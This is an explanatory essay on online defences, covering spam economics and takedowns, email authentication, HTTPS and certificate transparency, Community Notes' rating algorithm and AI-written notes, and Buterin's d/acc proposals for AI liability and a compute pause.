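Law helped in a less visible way by letting others block spam. Since 1996, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act has protected American internet companies that, in good faith, filter material they consider objectionable. In 2006 an American court ordered Spamhaus, a non-profit that runs blocklists, to pay $11.7 million to a bulk emailer it had listed, after Spamhaus stopped defending the case. Later rulings cut the award to $3. If such claims had regularly succeeded, running a filter would have been much riskier.

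### What a spammer earned

Spam continued because it was profitable, but for years nobody outside the business knew how profitable. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, found out by infiltrating the Storm botnet, a network of infected computers that followed a criminal's orders. Storm passed its orders through intermediate machines. The researchers ran eight of these and altered the orders so that links in the spam led to their own imitation of the advertised online pharmacy. The imitation site recorded when a visitor tried to buy something but did not collect names or card numbers.

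| Stage, over 26 days | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages the botnet tried to send | 347,590,389 |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |

That is one purchase for every 12.4 million messages. About three-quarters of the messages failed before reaching a content filter, because the address did not exist or the receiving server refused the sender. Filters stopped nearly all of the rest at the large providers. In the researchers' test accounts, about 7 in 100,000 of the pharmacy messages reached a Gmail inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox.

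The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88. The researchers estimated that they had seen 1.5 per cent of the botnet's activity, so the whole campaign probably brought in about $7,000 a day. Sending the study's messages through a rented botnet, at the going rate of just under $80 per million, would have cost more than $25,000, roughly ten times what they earned. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's owners were probably sending the spam themselves, and that their margins were thin enough for new defences to hurt them. They also warned against applying their rates to other spam, since they had studied one botnet over a few weeks.

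Even a tiny charge per email would probably have made this campaign unprofitable. In 2004 Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, proposed charging postage for email. At one hundredth of a cent for each of the 82.7 million accepted messages, postage would have come to $8,270, three times the campaign's revenue. But many people wanted email to stay free, and the charges might have fallen on the owners of the infected computers in the botnet rather than on the spammers.

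### Disconnecting McColo

The computers in a botnet take orders from control servers, and in 2008 several of the largest botnets had their control servers at McColo, a hosting company in California. Complaints to McColo had achieved nothing. On 11 November, after a *Washington Post* investigation, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet disconnected it. Six major botnets immediately lost contact with their controllers (Clayton, 2009, *How much did shutting down McColo help?*).

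Google (2009) saw spam fall by 70 per cent after the shutdown. Spamhaus measured a fall of about 60 per cent and noted that other reported falls ranged from 5 to 90 per cent, probably because some companies counted only the spam that had got past blocklists. At a British provider with about 150,000 customers, Clayton found that blocklists caught a smaller share of spam after the shutdown, which had therefore mostly removed messages that they would have stopped anyway. Users with good spam defences noticed less change than the people who paid for the servers.

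The drop did not last. By January, spam at Google had risen 156 per cent from its low point, which put it at about 77 per cent of the earlier level:

0.30 × 2.56 = 0.77.

Spam volume was back to normal in the second half of March, a little over four months after the disconnection, according to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009). The disconnection had left the computers infected, and spammers had built new botnets that seemed less dependent on any one host. When a Latvian host, Real Host, lost its connection in August 2009, spam fell by 38 per cent but recovered within days (Virus Bulletin, *Take-down of rogue ISP sees temporary drop in spam levels*, 2009).

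McColo was shut down after a newspaper embarrassed two companies into enforcing their contracts, with no new device or law involved. For a few weeks, the shutdown removed more spam from the network than any single improvement in filtering. However, a filter keeps working when spammers change hosts, while the shutdown approach requires someone to find and disconnect each new host.

### Cutting off the money

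Levchenko and colleagues looked for a part of the business that spammers could not replace so easily. They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, identified who was selling the goods, and placed more than 100 orders for pills, imitation watches and pirated software.

A new domain name cost as little as a dollar, and there were thousands of places to host a website. Banks were much scarcer, and just three handled the payments for over 95 per cent of the goods advertised in the spam. Opening another account took days or weeks, because few banks would knowingly serve such sellers and those that did demanded checks and deposits. The researchers proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the banks involved. A list of such banks could be updated faster than sellers could find new ones.

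Card networks and brand owners soon tried a related method. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, describe how it worked:

1. An investigator orders a product from a site that spammers advertise.
2. The card record shows which bank collected the money.
3. The owner of the brand complains to Visa or MasterCard.
4. The card network demands that the bank act, and can fine it or expel it.
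5. The bank closes the seller's account, often keeping money it had held back to cover refunds.

The seller's account almost always disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The consequences depended on what the seller sold. Starting in November 2011, one large software company complained about every account it could find, and kept complaining when sellers opened new ones. Within weeks, a participant on a Russian-language forum announced that all the programs selling pirated software had closed. In fact, some had survived by dropping that company's products and selling other brands.

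Online pharmacies adapted better than software sellers. Of the 32 pharmacy accounts that went out of use after complaints, only four belonged to sellers that could no longer take the researchers' orders at all, compared with six of 16 for software. Pharmacies found new banks, disguised drug sales as groceries or cosmetics, and asked new customers for a photo of their identity card to keep investigators out. They still lost business. One marketer wrote that Visa was "burning us with napalm", and another complained that only about a tenth of orders were going through.

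Stefan Savage, who worked on all three studies, later judged that the method had worked "amazingly well" (Savage (2013), slides for a talk). He had helped to propose it, but the evidence from pirated software supports his judgement. Sellers kept adapting, though. McCoy, in *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, describes payment companies serving spammers that built filters to recognise and reject test purchases, and shared blacklists of suspected investigators.

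None of this shows how much less spam people received, because McCoy and colleagues tracked merchant accounts, not messages. Others also acted against spam in the same period. In March 2011, for example, Microsoft used a court order to seize the computers that controlled Rustock, one of the largest spam botnets. The payment campaign did nothing about phishing, which does not need a merchant account.

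Savage told Krebs on Security (2012) that cutting off payments "doesn't require a judge". That made the method fast, but sellers could not object in court before losing an account. Card networks have used the same power in more contentious cases. In December 2010 Visa and MasterCard stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret American diplomatic cables, although no court had convicted it of anything.

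### How a mail server checks the sender

The original design of email let anyone write any address in the "From" line, just as anyone can write a false return address on an envelope. Filters could record how each sender behaved, but a spammer could use the address of a sender with a good record. Three standards now make this harder by using the domain name system, a public directory where the owner of a domain such as bank.example can publish information.

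- **SPF (Sender Policy Framework):** The bank publishes a list of the computers allowed to send its mail. When a message arrives, the receiving server looks up the list and checks whether the sending computer is on it. SPF checks a return address that readers normally do not see, and it often fails when someone forwards a message.
- **DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail):** The bank's server uses a secret key to add a digital signature to each message. The receiving server finds the matching public key in the directory and uses it to check the signature. A valid signature shows that the domain's owner approved the message and that nobody has since changed the signed parts.
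- **DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance):** The receiving server checks that the domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the visible "From" line. If neither matches, the server consults the bank's published policy, which may ask it to deliver the message anyway, treat it as suspicious or reject it.

Suppose a criminal who owns thief.example sends a message that appears to come from bank.example. The message can pass SPF and DKIM for thief.example, but it fails DMARC because the reader sees bank.example as the sender. If the bank has asked mail providers to reject such messages, the customer should never see it.

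Engineers and companies wrote these standards without waiting for a law. DKIM combined designs from Yahoo and Cisco, and a group that included Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and PayPal announced DMARC in 2012. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a voluntary standards body, published all three. But the government encouraged the work. According to ClickZ's *Is CAN-SPAM Effective?*, the FTC's 2005 report on CAN-SPAM called for senders to authenticate their domains.

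Companies were slow to adopt authentication because they gained little from it while mail without it still arrived. Google and Yahoo changed that in February 2024. Anyone sending more than about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses had to use all three standards, keep spam complaints below 0.3 per cent and let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click. Yahoo set similar rules for bulk senders. Google reported that Gmail users received 65 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages that year.

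The two companies also gave senders two days to act on a request to unsubscribe, compared with the ten business days CAN-SPAM allows. Twenty years after Congress chose an opt-out rule, private companies were enforcing a stricter one. They could enforce it against senders in any country, because anyone who wants to reach Gmail users has to meet Google's requirements.

Authentication does not identify spam, because a spammer can register a new domain, set up all three standards correctly and send authenticated junk. But that domain then gets a bad reputation, which the spammer cannot pass on to a bank. Providers need filters as well as the standards to keep out spam from properly identified strangers, but if they relied on filters alone, criminals could again impersonate trusted senders. This is good evidence for the joint version of the claim, though the institutions here are a standards body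 and two companies that set rules, and legislators gave little direct help.

The standards have also harmed people who did nothing wrong. In April 2014 Yahoo began asking other providers to reject any message that had a Yahoo address in its "From" line and failed DMARC. Many discussion lists add a footer to each message or change its subject line, which breaks the DKIM signature. Posts from members with Yahoo addresses bounced, and some lists automatically removed other members whose providers had rejected those posts.

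### What remains of the problem

One filtering company estimated that spam made up 70 per cent of email in 2004, and Cisco put it at 65 per cent in 2017 (Krebs on Security, 2017). Coyne puts it at nearly half now, or about 160 billion messages a day. The share has fallen, but the number of spam messages probably has not, since Kanich and colleagues cite a 2008 estimate of over 120 billion a day. The companies count spam in different ways, so small differences between their estimates mean little.

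The economists Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated in *The Economics of Spam* (2012) that spam cost American businesses and consumers almost $20 billion a year, counting both wasted time and the cost of defences such as filters. Spammers and the merchants they advertised earned about $200 million a year worldwide, so society lost roughly $100 for every dollar they earned. Both totals are rough, but even if the cost estimate were five times too high, the loss would still be $20 for every dollar.

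Some of the harm now comes from fewer, more profitable messages. The FBI recorded about $2.8 billion in American losses from business email compromise in 2024, around 14 times what Rao and Reiley estimated all spammers earned. Much of that fraud depends on one convincing message to the right employee, and a filter trained on mass mailings may not recognise it.

Spam has also spread to text messages, phone calls, search results and social media. Americans reported losing $470 million in 2024 to scams that began with a text, about five times as much as in 2020, according to the FTC. Better email filters may have pushed some criminals towards phones, but nobody has shown how much of the growth this explains. Email was still the most common way for scammers to contact the people who reported fraud to the FTC in 2024. Scammers would probably have adopted texting even if email filters had been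 worse, because it became cheap and nearly everyone now carries a phone.

### Fewer companies running email

Email began as an open system in which any organisation could run its own server and exchange messages with every other. This is still possible in principle, but a new server has no reputation, and large providers may treat its mail as suspicious until it builds one. The owner has to set up authentication, watch the blocklists and persuade a provider to reconsider when legitimate messages don't arrive. Many organisations have decided it is easier to pay Google or Microsoft to run their email.

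Large providers also filter spam better because, like Hotmail, they can learn from far more mail. Better filtering attracts more users, whose reports improve the filter further. Free storage and convenient software also attracted people, so spam is only part of the reason email became concentrated.

Buterin considers this concentration a setback and attributes it to the need to protect against spam. He wants to spread power as well as improve defence, and in email the two aims have conflicted. The concentration also made the 2024 rules effective. If a thousand medium-sized providers had shared the market, no two of them could have made the world's bulk senders authenticate their mail.

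## Encrypted web traffic and crowd-sourced fact-checks

Web browsers use HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, to check who runs a website, much as mail servers check who sent a message. Nearly all web browsing now uses HTTPS, and Vitalik Buterin cites it as an example of how painless a digital defence can be. He also praises Community Notes, which lets volunteers attach corrections to misleading posts on X, formerly Twitter. Community Notes slows the spread of the posts it corrects, but most of the notes volunteers write never appear.

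In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) calls protection "cyber-defence" when people readily agree on who the attacker is, as when someone breaks into a digital wallet, and "info-defence" when they don't, as with many disputed political claims. HTTPS is cyber-defence and Community Notes is info-defence, so comparing them can help test whether agreement about the attacker explains why some remedies work better than others.

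### Buterin's debate with Noah Smith

Buterin used both examples against the economist Noah Smith in the Bankless podcast episode *The Case for Authoritarianism* (2024). Smith was making the best case he could for a view he did not strongly hold, that the internet may help dictatorships outcompete democracies. He argued that free societies have done well partly because markets, elections and open debate collect information from millions of people, but that authoritarian governments can now gather much of that information by watching what their citizens do online. He added that falsehoods have become very easy to produce, and that refuting them takes time people could spend on something more useful. Smith called these contests between falsehoods and refutations "information tournaments".

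One of the hosts objected that the printing press had also made information cheaper, and that it had led to more freedom. Smith replied that the effect could reverse. The first drops in the price of information might bring large benefits that then level off, while the burden of fighting falsehoods keeps growing until it outweighs them. If so, the benefits of print would be poor evidence about the internet. Smith offered no measurements to show that the burden had outgrown the benefits.

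Buterin answered that defence can be much less inconvenient online than in the physical world. Body armour is hot and uncomfortable, but browsing with HTTPS in 2024 felt no different from browsing without it in 2009. He immediately admitted on Bankless that this was an "artificially unreasonable example", because HTTPS is cyber-defence and Smith was worried about propaganda. For info-defence he pointed to Community Notes, prediction markets, and people leaving large public platforms for smaller ones and private group chats. Smith liked the point about smaller groups, since their members spend less time refuting strangers.

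### What HTTPS protects against

Without HTTPS, a web page travels as readable text through equipment that neither the reader nor the website controls, such as a café's router. Anyone who controls that equipment can copy a password or alter the page. In October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free browser add-on that let people take over the Facebook accounts of others on the same open Wi-Fi network. He wanted to embarrass websites into using encryption.

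Encryption alone would not be enough, because a customer could have a perfectly private conversation with an impostor. HTTPS therefore also uses certificates, which work like this:

1. The owner of bank.example creates two matching keys, one secret and one public.
2. A certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers trust, checks that the applicant controls bank.example. For example, it may ask the applicant to put a particular file on the site.
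3. The authority digitally signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to bank.example.
4. When a customer visits, the browser checks the signature against its built-in list of trusted authorities. The bank's server proves that it holds the secret key.
5. The browser and server agree on a temporary key, which they use to encrypt the rest of the visit and detect any changes.

A certificate shows that the browser has reached bank.example, but not that the people running the site are honest. A criminal who registers bank-login.example can get a valid certificate for that address.

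The system also had a serious weakness, because any trusted authority could sign a certificate for any website. If browsers trusted 100 authorities, an attacker needed to break into only one.

### DigiNotar and the public logs

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept Gmail traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not tell the browser makers, who learned of it in late August after a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser. Chrome showed the warning because it carried its own list of the correct keys for Google's sites.

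Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists within days, and the company was bankrupt within a month. The Dutch government had relied on DigiNotar for its own websites, so it took over the company's operations while officials replaced the certificates.

Google's engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that became an experimental internet standard in 2013. The logs use cryptography to reveal if anyone removes or alters an entry. A bank can monitor them and quickly see if an authority has issued a certificate in its name without permission. An intruder can still obtain a false certificate, but using it secretly for weeks is much harder.

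In 2015 the logs revealed that Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued certificates for google.com that Google had not requested. Google and other browser makers later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected newly issued certificates that come without proof that they were logged.

### How HTTPS became nearly universal

HTTPS dates from the mid-1990s, but for two decades most sites used it only for payments and passwords, if at all. Certificates usually cost money, and site owners had to install and renew them by hand. In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents showing how much internet traffic intelligence agencies were collecting, which gave engineers and companies a strong reason to encrypt more of it.

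The non-profit certificate authority Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015. Its founders included people from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the University of Michigan. It issued free certificates and published software that obtained and renewed them automatically. An established authority vouched for it, so existing browsers accepted its certificates from the start.

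Browser makers also pressed site owners to use HTTPS. In January 2017 Chrome began to label pages "Not secure" if they collected passwords or card numbers without it. In July 2018 Chrome extended the label to every page without HTTPS, including those that only listed a shop's opening hours.

Google reports that 30 to 45 per cent of page loads in Chrome used HTTPS in 2015, depending on the type of device. The share had reached 95 to 99 per cent by about 2020 and has changed little since. Each step in this rise combined a technique with some form of coordination.

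| Step | Technology | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Removing DigiNotar, 2011 | Updates that deleted it from browsers | Browser makers acted within days of each other, and the Dutch government stepped in |
| Public logs, from 2013 | Lists that nobody can secretly alter | Browser makers refused certificates without proof of logging |
| Let's Encrypt, from 2015 | Software that obtains and renews certificates | Donors and sponsors paid, and another authority vouched for it |
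| Browser warnings, 2017 and 2018 | A label beside the address | Browser makers risked annoying users and site owners |

If the browser makers had dropped their rules but kept the software, certificate authorities could have left certificates out of the logs, and many site owners would have had less reason to switch to HTTPS. Without the software, the rules would have meant years of tedious work for the owners of millions of small sites. HTTPS therefore supports the joint version of the claim. Governments helped a little, as when the White House ordered American federal agencies in 2015 to adopt HTTPS on their public sites, but companies and non-profits did most of the coordinating.

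The adoption figures measure the use of encryption, and nobody has comparable figures for how often people intercepted web traffic before and after its adoption. But Firesheep's method does not work on a site that encrypts every page, so the harm it exposed has almost certainly become much rarer.

Criminals can still use fake websites to steal passwords. By 2021, more than four in five phishing sites used HTTPS, according to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Chrome replaced its padlock icon in 2023, partly because many people thought it meant that a site was trustworthy. Encryption also gives censors a reason to block a whole site, such as Wikipedia, because they may be unable to see which article someone is reading.

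### How Community Notes chooses what to show

On X, any contributor can propose a note on a post, and other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Counting votes would let the larger political camp decide, so X looks for notes that people with different views both like. As the blog post *Community Notes by X* explains, the program turns the three ratings into 1, 0.5 and 0, and models each one as a sum of four terms:

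rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- **μ** is a baseline shared by all ratings.
- **i_u** is higher for a rater, u, who tends to rate every note generously.
- **i_n** is the note's own score, meaning the support for note n that the other terms do not explain.
- **f_u** and **f_n** place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

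The program infers contributors' viewpoints from which notes they like, without data on how they vote. It searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings. It penalises large values of i_n more than large values of f_n, so it attributes support for a note to shared viewpoint where it can. In the basic version that X published, a note appears if i_n is at least 0.40.

Suppose 80 raters belong to a left-wing camp with f_u = 1 and 20 to a right-wing camp with f_u = −1. To keep the example simple, set μ to 0.30 and i_u to zero for everyone, and ignore the penalties. All 80 left-wing raters find note A helpful, and all 20 right-wing raters find it unhelpful. The two camps give

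0.30 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.30 + i_n − f_n = 0,

so i_n = 0.20 and f_n = 0.50. Three-quarters of each camp find note B helpful, so viewpoint explains nothing, f_n is zero, and i_n = 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45.

| | Left-wing raters who like it | Right-wing raters who like it | Overall support | i_n | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0.20 | Stays hidden |
| Note B | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 0.45 | Appears |

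Note B appears even though note A has more supporters, because support for note B does not depend on politics. X's current program adds more models and checks. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the system for X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a note effectively needs at least ten ratings before it can appear.

The formula measures agreement rather than truth, though the two often coincide. A 2024 study that Miller and colleagues cite found that 97 per cent of a sample of notes about Covid vaccines were entirely accurate. But an accurate note stays hidden if only one side likes it or too few people have rated it.

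### How much notes reduce sharing

The best evidence on sharing comes from *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025). The study tracked 40,078 posts with proposed notes from March to June 2023. Notes appeared on 6,757 of them, or 16.9 per cent. For each of these posts, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes had not appeared, with weights chosen to match the post's spread until its note appeared. Any later difference between the post and its control was their estimate of the note's effect.

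After a note appeared, posts received 46.1 per cent fewer reposts and 13.5 per cent fewer views than expected. Over a post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.6 per cent for reposts and 5.5 per cent for views, because notes came late. The average noted post would have had 2,234 reposts without a note and had 1,975 with one. The 259 missing reposts were 46.1 per cent of those expected after the note, so the expected number was

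259 ÷ 0.461 ≈ 562.

The other 1,672 reposts, about three-quarters of the total, had already happened.

Posts whose notes failed may differ from posts whose notes succeeded, for instance by being more partisan or less clearly false. Slaughter and colleagues checked their method by pretending that each note had appeared an hour earlier, and found no effect during that hour, as they should have. This result makes the estimate more credible, although a difference that emerged only later could still affect it.

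Most posts with a proposed note never got one, which reduces the overall effect further. If noted posts were as popular as the rest, notes would have prevented about

0.169 × 0.116 ≈ 2 per cent

of reposts across all the posts for which someone had proposed a note. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because popular posts attract more raters.

This helps to explain two results that seem to conflict. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) points out that Chuai and colleagues found a 61 per cent reduction in the spread of misleading posts in one paper and no effect on engagement in another. The 61 per cent is the effect of displaying notes on particular posts. The other paper examined whether engagement with misleading posts fell when X introduced the system, and suggested that notes came too slowly to affect the early burst of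 sharing. Notes can therefore work well on the posts that get them but make little difference across the platform.

X could do more with the notes it shows. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) explains that neither X nor Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, automatically limits the reach of posts that have notes. It also cites evidence that notes provoke angrier replies and sometimes bring the corrected account more likes and followers.

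### Missing notes

A later study, R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Fewer than one in ten had appeared. Nearly four in five of the notes that people wrote were still waiting for more ratings. Some had too few raters, and others had plenty of support but only from one side. Those that got a verdict, favourable or not, typically waited about six hours, and a tenth waited nearly two days.

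Among notes written by people, only 5.7 per cent of those about politics appeared, compared with 8.9 per cent overall. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, looked for X posts with false claims about the vote. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that 93.1 per cent of the posts it found had no note. X's owner, Elon Musk, had promoted at least four of the false claims, and none of those posts carried a note. NewsGuard chose a subject on which raters are deeply divided, so we can learn little from the result about how well notes work against false health claims or faked photographs.

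*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes one such failure. In the Los Angeles mayoral election, influencers shared screenshots of changing vote totals as evidence of fraud against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials all disputed this. People and AI programs proposed notes, but none got enough support across the political divide.

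Other companies have nevertheless copied the system. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop paying professional fact-checkers in the United States and use community notes instead. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) examined posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0 per cent of those on Instagram had a note, compared with 20.5 per cent on X. Meta said it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did with fact-checkers. Both can be true, because volunteers choose different posts to correct. In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, although its Oversight Board, which it funds to review its moderation decisions, had said they were not an adequate replacement for fact-checking.

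### Notes written by AI

X began accepting notes from AI programs in September 2025. Early on, eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10 per cent of the notes that appeared each day, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight accounts wrote 50.3 per cent, the newsletter Indicator found. DiResta later reported that X itself ran the six dominant accounts, though Indicator had attributed all eight to hobbyists and researchers. Miller and colleagues confirm that X's own program wrote 52 per cent of the notes that appeared in June.

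The number of notes appearing each day rose by 86 per cent between September 2025 and September 2026. People still rate every note, and they seem to like the ones that AI programs write. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), a field test on X, compared 1,614 notes from the researchers' own AI writer with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. Raters across the political spectrum judged the AI notes more favourably. R Street found that 18.0 per cent of AI notes appeared, about twice the rate for notes by people. The most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary, often because the program had corrected a joke.

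AI writers have made drafting faster, but the notes still have to wait for volunteers to rate them. X's program saves the volunteers' time by choosing posts that seem likely to get a successful note and deleting drafts with poor early ratings, sometimes after only three. This probably directs effort away from claims the two camps will not agree on. With this program, one company also runs the platform, maintains the voting rule and writes most of the corrections.

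### Agreement about the attacker

Buterin's distinction explains part of the difference between HTTPS and Community Notes. Nobody in the browser industry defended the DigiNotar intruder, so browser makers could act in days without holding a vote. In the Los Angeles election, many raters thought the people who posted the fraud claims were exposing an attack rather than committing one.

But the history of HTTPS shows that agreement was not enough. People agreed as much in 1996 as in 2015 that stealing card numbers from web traffic was a crime, yet most page loads in Chrome were still unencrypted in 2015. HTTPS became universal after certificates became free and automatic and browsers began to display warnings. Agreement probably made the warnings easier to accept, but it cannot explain why adoption rose when it did. Almost everyone also agrees that phishers are attackers, yet phishers still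 steal billions.

Not everyone agreed about HTTPS either. In 2019 Kazakhstan's government told citizens to install a certificate that would let it read their encrypted traffic, and said this would protect them from online threats. Google, Mozilla and Apple treated the government as the attacker and blocked the certificate in their browsers. They did not need Kazakhstan's agreement because they controlled the software its citizens used.

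Some political notes written by people may fail to appear on Community Notes because they are badly written, rather than because the two sides cannot agree on the facts. On political subjects, 15.8 per cent of AI-written notes appeared, nearly three times the rate for notes by people. Raters also marked AI notes as biased or speculative less often. The comparison is imperfect because the programs and the volunteers did not correct the same posts.

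HTTPS also addresses an easier problem than crowd-sourced fact-checks do. A browser can check a signature in a fraction of a second, before the page appears, and the result does not depend on anyone's opinion. Someone has to find out what happened before writing a note, which usually appears after most of the sharing is over. Even if every rater shared the same politics, a note that took six hours to appear would miss much of the post's audience.

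The companies' incentives differ too. Google earns more if people trust the web enough to shop and search on it, so it had good reason to penalize sites that did not encrypt. X earns money from attention, including attention to false posts, and its owner is among the people whose posts the notes should correct.

### A voting rule as an institution

Community Notes is partly a technological fix and partly an institution, because it relies on a voting rule. That rule stops the larger camp from imposing its view, as did the rule that the Peace of Westphalia set for religious disputes in the Holy Roman Empire's diet. Both rules have the drawback that either side can block a decision.

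Community Notes needs both computers and volunteers to apply the rule. The diet's members already knew who was Catholic and who was Protestant, whereas X has to infer the camps from tens of millions of ratings, which no committee could do by hand. That makes Community Notes a technical advance, but if the volunteers left, the software would have no ratings and could not show any notes. Buterin himself writes that info-defence is more collective than cyber-defence, because it has to draw on a large group of people to judge what is true.

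Notes also depend on older institutions. Borenstein and colleagues, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that notes about already documented falsehoods are twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other sources. R Street found that AI writers often cite news agencies and fact-checkers such as Reuters, Snopes and AFP. DiResta's own AI writer often cannot read state and local government websites, which block automated visitors, so it cannot use their information until a journalist or fact-checker publishes it. When Meta ended its payments to fact-checkers in the United States, it reduced the funding for some of the research that good notes rely on.

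## Defensive AI development and the arguments from history

People built most of the defences against spam, interception and online falsehood after the harm had begun. Programmers wrote statistical spam filters when inboxes were already full, and browser makers demanded public certificate logs only after the DigiNotar break-in. Some philosophers and technologists want to build defences against the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) before those harms begin. History supports their plan only if AI is similar enough to print, radio and email, and it may differ in important ways.

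### Changing the order of inventions

Differential technology development means advancing protective technologies ahead of the dangerous ones they guard against. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The idea usually includes both speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) recommended that governments, philanthropists and companies that fund or regulate research delay dangerous technologies and speed up those that reduce the danger. Efforts to make innovation responsible had mostly dealt with one technology at a time, but one technology can change the risk from another. It can protect people, as air filters do against a virus, or replace the dangerous technology, as solar panels do with coal power. The order in which technologies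 arrive is therefore important. Suppose that a tool for designing dangerous viruses will be ready in 2030, and air filters good enough to stop them in 2034. Delaying the tool by one year and bringing the filters forward by three would close the gap without a permanent ban on the tool.

Sandbrink and colleagues add that the approach may still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. Spam filters, for example, became good about 25 years after the first spam email.

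People used this strategy long before it had a name. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period who tried to make aggressive war impractical. They developed and spread methods of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack. Their example is not encouraging, because the state of Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BC.

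Someone also has to pay for defences that benefit everybody. Buterin wrote in a 2023 essay that the pursuit of profit would not automatically lead to the right technologies. After the essay, the startup investor Entrepreneur First opened a programme for founders of defensive companies, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Buterin. The investor pays the founders' living expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000.

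### Buterin's 2025 revision

Buterin's version of the idea, d/acc, adds the condition that defences should work without assuming that good people, or good AI systems, are in charge (Buterin, 2025, *d/acc*). He argues that a central authority strong enough to protect everyone may itself become the source of danger. But he thinks spreading power without improving defence is also risky, because when attack is easy, somebody can pose as a protector and stay in control permanently.

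He illustrates the aim with a hypothetical pandemic in 2042. Air filters already slow the virus, pocket testers detect it in one breath, and laboratories anywhere can make a vaccine from published instructions. Without orders from anyone, about 60 per cent of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home when infected, and the outbreak ends within two months.

The criticism he found most convincing was that this takes too long. Some AI safety researchers expected AI as capable as people within three years and superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, three years after that. If they were right, speeding up good technologies would not be enough, and governments would also have to slow down dangerous ones. He had not said how in 2023, but in January 2025 he proposed two ways.

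The milder proposal is legal liability, which would let people sue over harm caused by AI. Buterin would start with the users of an AI system, because they decide what it does. Some users could never pay for a catastrophe and others are anonymous, so he would also let victims sue the companies that develop AI models or run them as a service. He suggests going further and making owners liable if an AI system hacks their computers and uses them to do catastrophic damage. A cloud company would then have a strong reason to secure its machines, though the rule would also penalise some victims of an attack. He prefers liability to detailed technical rules because the details go out of date quickly. A 2024 California bill, for example, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for $6 million.

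If liability is not enough, he proposes a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Manufacturers would fit industrial AI hardware, but not laptops, with a chip that lets the hardware run only if it receives weekly signatures from three international bodies. At least one of them would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so no government could stop its rivals' hardware while keeping its own running.

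If available computing power had been doubling every year, a 90 per cent cut would take it back to its level about 3.3 years earlier, because 2^3.3 ≈ 10. A 99 per cent cut would take it back about 6.6 years.

Buterin calls both measures "temporary stopgaps". He expects a laptop to be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do about five years earlier, so people would have to use the delay to build lasting defences. He also thinks armed forces are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own forces from safety rules. The pause would also take years to prepare, because hardware made before the rule would lack the chip.

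The revision makes d/acc depend more openly on institutions. Courts would have to award damages, and three international bodies would have to agree every week to let the machines run.

### The dispute over Plan C

In his most recent statement, from 28 November 2026, Buterin rejects a plan that would leave defence to a few companies. The blogger Scott Alexander had defended this plan, which he called Plan C. Under it, companies that take safety seriously would build very powerful AI before anyone else, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. Plan C is not Alexander's first choice, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause.

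Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied with an argument from one of Alexander's own essays. Alexander had praised "asymmetric" weapons, which work better for people who are in the right. Logical debate is one, because true claims are easier to support with evidence than false ones, whereas violence works equally well for everyone. Buterin thinks Plan C isn't asymmetric in this way. He compares it to openly nationalist calls for America to win the AI race, because under both, the side that thinks itself good should go faster. He has only "medium confidence" in his views on AI.

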